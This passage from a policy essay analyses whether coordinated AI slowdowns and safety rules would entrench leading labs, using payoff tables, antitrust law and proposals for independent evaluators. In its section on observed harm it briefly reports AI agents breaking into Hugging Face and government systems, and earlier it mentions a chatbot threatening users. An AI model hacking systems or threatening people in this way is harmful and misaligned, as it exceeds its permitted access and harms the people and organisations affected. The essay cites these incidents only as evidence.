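Labs that slowed down together could profit by spending less, whereas members of a price cartel profit by charging more. Suppose two equal labs each have $50 billion a year to divide between research and profit. A lab that races spends $20 billion on research, and one that slows down spends $10 billion. If only one slows down, it loses $15 billion in sales to the other. The table shows a lab's annual profit in each case.

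| | Its rival races | Its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| The lab races | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| The lab slows down | $25 billion | $40 billion |

Each lab keeps $5 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race, and each ends up $10 billion poorer than if both had slowed down. An enforceable agreement to slow down would make both labs richer, but their customers would wait longer for better models.

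The table describes both a cartel's problem and a safety race, in which each lab would like to be more careful but can't risk being careful alone. One agreement could fix the race and raise profits, so we couldn't infer the labs' purpose from higher profits. Their use of the savings would be better evidence. If each lab spent its $10 billion on safety research, it would be no richer than before.

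Cartels also need to catch members who cheat. Stigler argued in 1964 that they often fail because members can secretly cut prices. Evaluators inside every lab could detect a company that was secretly breaking the agreed slowdown. An honest safety agreement would need the same monitoring, so the evaluators' presence isn't evidence of a cartel, but it would make one easier to run.

A slowdown could also hurt the leaders by forcing them to cut prices, since customers have more reason to choose the cheapest model if no lab can offer a better one. A slowdown would be much more profitable if the labs agreed on prices as well.

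### Who would keep the lead?

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mostly on which companies it binds. Suppose the leaders are ahead by 12 months of progress at a lab's normal pace. In the first two rows below, the companies bound by the rule move at half that pace. In the third, no company may go beyond the level the leaders have already reached.

| Rule | Lead after one year | After two years | After three years |
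|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders slow down | 6 months | None | Followers are 6 months ahead |
| Everyone slows down | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Everyone stops at a ceiling | None | None | None |

A slowdown that binds only the leading labs works poorly as a cartel, because they lose their lead to companies outside it. A capability ceiling that applies to every company lets followers catch up but not overtake. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing similarly, as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed.

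An incumbent should prefer a rule that slows everyone, because it preserves the lead and makes catching up take longer. A company 12 months behind would need two years instead of one to reach the leaders' current level. If it spent $333 million a year, like the entrant in the earlier examples, and couldn't cut its budget, the extra year would cost over a hundred times as much as a year of audits and paperwork. Supporters of pacing have more reason to worry about this cost to entrants than about compliance costs.

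These calculations assume that followers make progress on their own. But followers copy a good deal from the leaders, so they might slow down when the leaders do, even if no rule bound them. The calculations also leave out AI that speeds up AI research. If the best models help their owners build better ones, the leaders' advantage would grow if they didn't slow down, so they would be giving up more than the table shows.

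Amodei's second step is closest to the middle row, at least for frontier companies in democratic countries. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Read charitably, this means no lab would lose customers for being careful. But if he is right, the leading company would also keep its lead, and a challenger could fairly complain about that.

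Chinese labs would be free to keep going until the third step succeeded, so against them the plan would work more like the first row. Amodei wants to keep export controls on advanced chips in the meantime. Those controls would slow the followers too, which would help preserve the lead that a slowdown limited to democratic countries would otherwise erode.

### What the labs have done since

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, describes it as voluntary and not legally binding. None of these commitments is a limit on the pace of research.

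AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would let the companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if a lab thinks rules will take years and wants an agreement until then. They would also suit a lab that hoped the agreement would make the rules unnecessary.

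Anthropic slowed down alone in November. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can carry on as before.

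The delay could still be expensive. If the next model would raise Anthropic's $65 billion revenue by 10%, delaying its release by the full six weeks would cost the company about $750 million in sales. Anthropic can afford that, but a cartel member would expect its competitors to accept the same loss. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked in response who would benefit most from the rules Amodei was proposing. That is a fair question about the legislation, but the delay itself gives Anthropic's rivals six weeks to catch up.

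### What the law already allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so any lab may slow down by itself, and a rival may independently decide to do the same. Labs can generally share safety tests or develop common standards as long as they don't use them to shut out competitors. They may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law doesn't punish joint requests to the government. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

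An agreement to limit research or hold back products is much riskier. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. He had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and information sharing that plainly benefit the public.

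Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about safety cooperation. The most common answer was that Congress shouldn't create an exemption but that such guidance would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

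But a guidance letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing, as the four consumers did in September. Only Congress can remove that risk, which is the best argument for a narrow exemption. Lawfare suggests modeling it on the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would do something similar for AI labs, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Congress could pass that bill without permitting a slowdown, because sharing a warning about an attack doesn't require anyone to delay a product.

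### Making a slowdown less like a cartel

If Congress permitted an agreed slowdown, a government body should set the limit, check compliance and be able to end the arrangement. Labs that wrote and policed their own limit could tighten it when a challenger appeared. The terms should be public so that startups and customers can object to them. Because a brief freeze is worth far less to the leading labs than an indefinite one, the terms should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless officials find that the danger remains.

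The labs should share no information about prices or customers. That may not be enough, because AI companies also compete on release dates and model capabilities, which a pacing agreement covers. Evaluators could collect each lab's plans and tell the others only whether it had complied.

Amodei's November essay gives Congress a larger role. His five principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also opposes weakening existing liability law, so under his proposal a lab that obeyed the new rules could still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage on liability approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

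A limit imposed by Congress wouldn't be an agreement between competitors, so section 1 wouldn't apply to it. But if the limit slowed every company equally, it could protect the leaders as well as a cartel would. A ceiling on capability would instead let followers catch up, provided officials could measure capability well enough to enforce it.

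## If a rule favors incumbents, is that a reason to wait for observed harm?

Congress could limit the pace of AI development for good reasons and still help the leading labs stay ahead. Skeptics see effects like this as a reason to hold off on precautionary rules altogether. Their argument, which they seldom set out in full, runs roughly as follows:

1. Precautionary rules favor incumbents.
2. The resulting loss of competition is likely, while an AI catastrophe is speculative.
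3. Regulators should therefore wait until they observe harm.

Some precautionary rules don't favor incumbents. An approval requirement can cost an entrant months of spending, but a duty that binds only the six or eight richest developers raises their costs and not their rivals'. Dickinson, who accuses technology companies of turning public fears into "private moats", accepts that regulation isn't always futile or malign. Even if the skeptics are right about everything else, they have given a reason to oppose licenses but not yet incident reports.

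### Is one harm likely and the other speculative?

R Street describes the risk of AI systems turning on humanity as more theoretical than the risk to jobs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes others who want stronger evidence before governments act. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI aren't meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against.

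But nobody can show that the probability is small without being able to estimate it. A good safety record doesn't prove it either. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth launch, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine flights.

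The loss of competition is also a forecast. California's SB 53 is already in force, and there seems to be no documented case of it keeping a developer out of the market. Both sides can cite other industries, with skeptics pointing to what happened with airlines and medical devices and people who fear a catastrophe pointing to past disasters.

An unlikely harm can also matter more than a likely one if it is large enough. A rule is worth adopting if

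p × r × D > C

Suppose a rule costs the public $300 million a year, including any loss of competition, and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage. The rule breaks even if the yearly chance of the disaster without it is 0.3%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should want the rule and someone who thinks it is 0.1% should not, even if they agree about how the rule affects startups.

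### The case for waiting

Officials who write rules now must rely on the labs for much of what they know. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Developers have reportedly withheld model details from evaluators or given them very little time. Rules based on information from the labs may suit the leading labs' products and miss dangers those labs haven't disclosed.

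Barriers to entry also tend to outlast the reasons for them, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new trunk airlines for forty years. In the example above, suppose the yearly chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. If it is 0.1%, the rule does $200 million more harm than good each year, or $8 billion over forty years. If it is 1%, going without the rule for a year costs the public $700 million on average. Waiting a year is therefore the better bet if the rule would take forty years to repeal and the wait would reveal which chance is correct.

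The most serious argument for waiting is that if AI becomes as capable as the labs predict, it could be dangerous for a few companies to control it, or for a government to control those companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a regulatory scheme and lists abuse by the regulator among the ways the scheme could fail.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that groups other than the labs might capture a central AI agency. He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. But lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose work to AI, and they might press the agency to require, for example, that a licensed professional review model output that competes with their own work. Such a rule could protect their incomes without making AI safer.

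### What happens during the wait

Ball points out that tort law, which lets people sue over injury or damage, is already America's default way of governing frontier AI. If legislators wait, judges and juries will write the first standards one lawsuit at a time. He expects this to be especially hard on open-weight developers. A closed lab can always take more precautions than an open-weight developer can, so the open-weight developer might look negligent however careful it had been. Waiting could therefore hurt some of the companies the skeptics want to protect.

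Lawsuits are also poorly suited to catastrophes. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a lab that caused one would probably be unable to pay for the damage. The lab therefore has less reason to worry about the largest harms.

Incumbents may also grow stronger in the meantime. The labs' lobbying budgets have been growing fast, and the labs will probably have more influence over a law written in 2030 than over one written now. Governments may not notice in time, either. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew roughly 25% a year. At that rate, an industry grows more than ninefold in ten years.

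Companies can also capture rules written in response to observed harm. Congress gave the Civil Aeronautics Board control over entry into the airline industry after a series of fatal crashes. Andreessen's own example, the Dodd-Frank Act, followed the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis also leaves legislators little time to write rules, which helps any company that has already drafted some.

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the offshore drilling regulator had accepted gifts and meals from the companies it oversaw and approved inspection reports without proper checks, according to the blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026). Reform came only after the explosion had killed 11 workers, when the Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

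Skeptics rarely specify what harm they would need to observe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues also mention AI agents that hacked into government data. If these incidents count as observed harm, the skeptics' condition has already been met. Skeptics who don't count them because nobody died should say so, since they are asking the public to wait for deaths.

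### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting a year made sense in the example only because people learned during that year how dangerous AI was. Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence can make that evidence harder to get. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Companies also choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

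Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help produce the evidence.

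They propose 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, security documents, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had only one in place in February 2025, a government AI institute. State laws have since added others, such as California's incident reports. They call the downside of registration, that some companies might have to do more paperwork than officials intended, "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. The cost estimates for frontier developers support this view.

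A reporting duty is the best answer to the case for waiting, because it doesn't keep an entrant out for forty years and it gives officials information that the labs would otherwise control. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for policy based on evidence, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's own advisers, similarly recommended "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence was limited. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that reducing uncertainty was arguably a frontier regulator's chief task for now.

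Many people who ask for evidence might accept these duties. Casper and his co-authors criticize an article by 17 researchers that demanded a high standard of evidence, but the article applied that standard only to "highly committal" policies and itself called for a model registry and incident reporting. They also complain that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies, and they compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. Skeptics of precautionary rules also question their opponents' motives, and neither accusation proves much about whether the other side's argument is right.

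Some of the 15 measures could still favor incumbents. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. If the leading labs' documents became the benchmark, a startup with a different design might have to copy them in case it was sued. Another would require independent risk assessments, which cost far more than registration.

Skeptics also worry that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded officials to go further. Their reply is a little optimistic, because an agency that collects reports may want more power whatever the reports contain. The labs will also still write most of those reports.

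The argument is much weaker for release approval, which is a substantive rule. Approval can also produce evidence, since developers have to pass tests, but it makes a company wait while officials study the results. That wait can cost an entrant far more than paperwork does, so supporters of approval need evidence that the danger justifies the delay.

### Designs that favor incumbents less

The FRONTIER Act's tiers already place heavier duties on larger companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes duties that rise with a model's capability, grants for academic and nonprofit developers, free compliance software, and regulatory sandboxes, where startups can test products under lighter rules and official supervision. These measures would lower an entrant's fixed costs, but some would let officials choose who benefits. A startup with connections at the agency might get into a sandbox ahead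 of a better one. The leading labs could also lobby for higher thresholds.

A scheduled review can stop a rule from outlasting its purpose, but its effect depends largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. If the rule expires by default, a lab that dislikes it only has to delay its renewal. If the rule stays in force by default, delay helps any lab it protects. One compromise would be to let powers to block a release expire but keep reporting duties, because they are unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

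Governments could also pay for safety tests and give them away, so that entrants wouldn't have to develop their own. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is one model. The US government and carmakers fund it jointly, but independent committees evaluate the research. An industry could weaken a public testing program by persuading legislators to cut the program's budget, and neglect would do the same damage. Ball notes that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties support the controls.

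With open standards, every developer would know what it has to do. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes an unusually specific Chinese standard for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Other countries wouldn't want to copy the questions, because China uses its AI rules partly to control political speech. But a startup with no contacts in government can at least read the standard and test its own model.

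Large companies can still dominate the writing of a standard that anyone may read. Hadfield and Clark cite research that found industry groups sent 60% to 65% of the responses to drafts of American accounting standards. A startup may have no one to spare for standards meetings.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Outside evaluators usually work for frontier labs by invitation or for a fee. Kalkar and colleagues compare these evaluators to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which didn't reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

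Brundage and colleagues want independent third parties to do audits, and they don't consider a company's internal audit team independent enough. Some new state laws only partly address auditor independence. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of the labs. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but developers don't have to hire a designated evaluator.

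Kalkar and her co-authors propose to stop labs from choosing their own evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting test plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A lab could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators' pay wouldn't depend on whether the model passed or on how many faults they found.

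The fees would rise with company size, which could help entrants a great deal. Suppose 12 developers each need a $1 million audit, and together they spend $100 billion a year on AI. If they split the $12 million total in proportion to their AI spending, a company that spent $333 million would pay about $40,000 instead of $1 million.

Under this plan, labs would have less reason to lobby evaluators and more reason to lobby the committee that assigns them. They could also try to influence the definition of a qualified evaluator, perhaps by requiring experience at a frontier lab. Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope for a job at a lab would still apply. Fixed terms for committee members and rotation of evaluators would reduce these problems. The fees also need to be compulsory. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a trust to protect its independence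 but depends on Meta to keep adding money to it.

### Three alternatives to a central regulator

Ball, Hadfield and Clark, and Thomas would each give private bodies much of the work of a government regulator.

| | Ball's private governance | Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Thomas's self-regulatory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must labs take part? | No, but certified labs get protection from some lawsuits | Yes | Yes, if they are above set thresholds |
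| Who writes the detailed rules? | Competing private bodies | Competing private regulators, to meet goals the government sets | One industry body, subject to a government agency's approval |
| How the government keeps control | It licenses the bodies and can revoke their licenses | It licenses the regulators and checks their results | It supervises the body and can change its rules |

Under Ball's plan, the private bodies would publish safety standards and audit each member lab every year. A certified lab would be protected from tort suits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball wants several bodies to compete, so that some might specialize in startups or open-weight models.

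Labs might all choose the most lenient certifying body. Under Ball's remedy, if the government revoked a body's license, every lab it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including careful ones. That gives each lab a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. But if one body had certified OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, officials might not dare to revoke its license, because that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits. Thomas raises the opposite problem, that a specialized body with few members would put little peer pressure on them.

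Certification could also become compulsory in practice. A hospital's lawyers might insist on it, and investors might avoid a startup without the legal protection it provides. If the leading labs had shaped the main certifying body's standards, the startup would have to meet those standards or find another body willing to certify it.

Hadfield and Clark would instead require labs to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. Clark's own company, Anthropic, would be one of those labs. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that could show they achieved it. Labs could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. Competition should encourage investment in better ways of testing AI, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to develop themselves.

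A private regulator that wants a lab's business has a reason to help it cheat. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of what happens when governments neglect oversight. They also warn that the market for private regulation may not work if there are only two or three companies to regulate. There are more frontier AI companies than that, but a private regulator might still struggle to survive losing OpenAI or Anthropic as a customer.

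Catastrophic risk is harder to regulate this way than car accidents, because officials can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge whether a testing company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't help attackers. Thomas objects that the experts would have to run their own tests to check, which would duplicate the private regulators' work.

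Thomas, a Harvard law student writing in Lawfare, proposes a body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator that also inspired Hassabis. Congress would give legal powers to the labs' Frontier Model Forum and require frontier developers to join. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The body could fine a lab, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, shut the lab down. Small rule changes would take effect at once, though the supervising agency could suspend them afterwards.

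This plan gives incumbents the most direct role in writing rules. Thomas admits that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members is a capture risk, but he thinks it poses little threat to entrants because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and "compliance costs are not a meaningful moat." That is true of paperwork, but the body could also set long minimum testing periods, which would hurt an entrant more than the labs that voted for them. The labs could instead use the body to agree on weak rules, or to slow down together under legal protection.

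Finance has had similar trouble with self-regulation. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high. The government responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public. An AI body would need such seats from the start, and an agency willing to strike down rules that mainly delay newcomers. Thomas would also open major rule changes to public comment, so that newcomers and their investors could object before the changes took effect.
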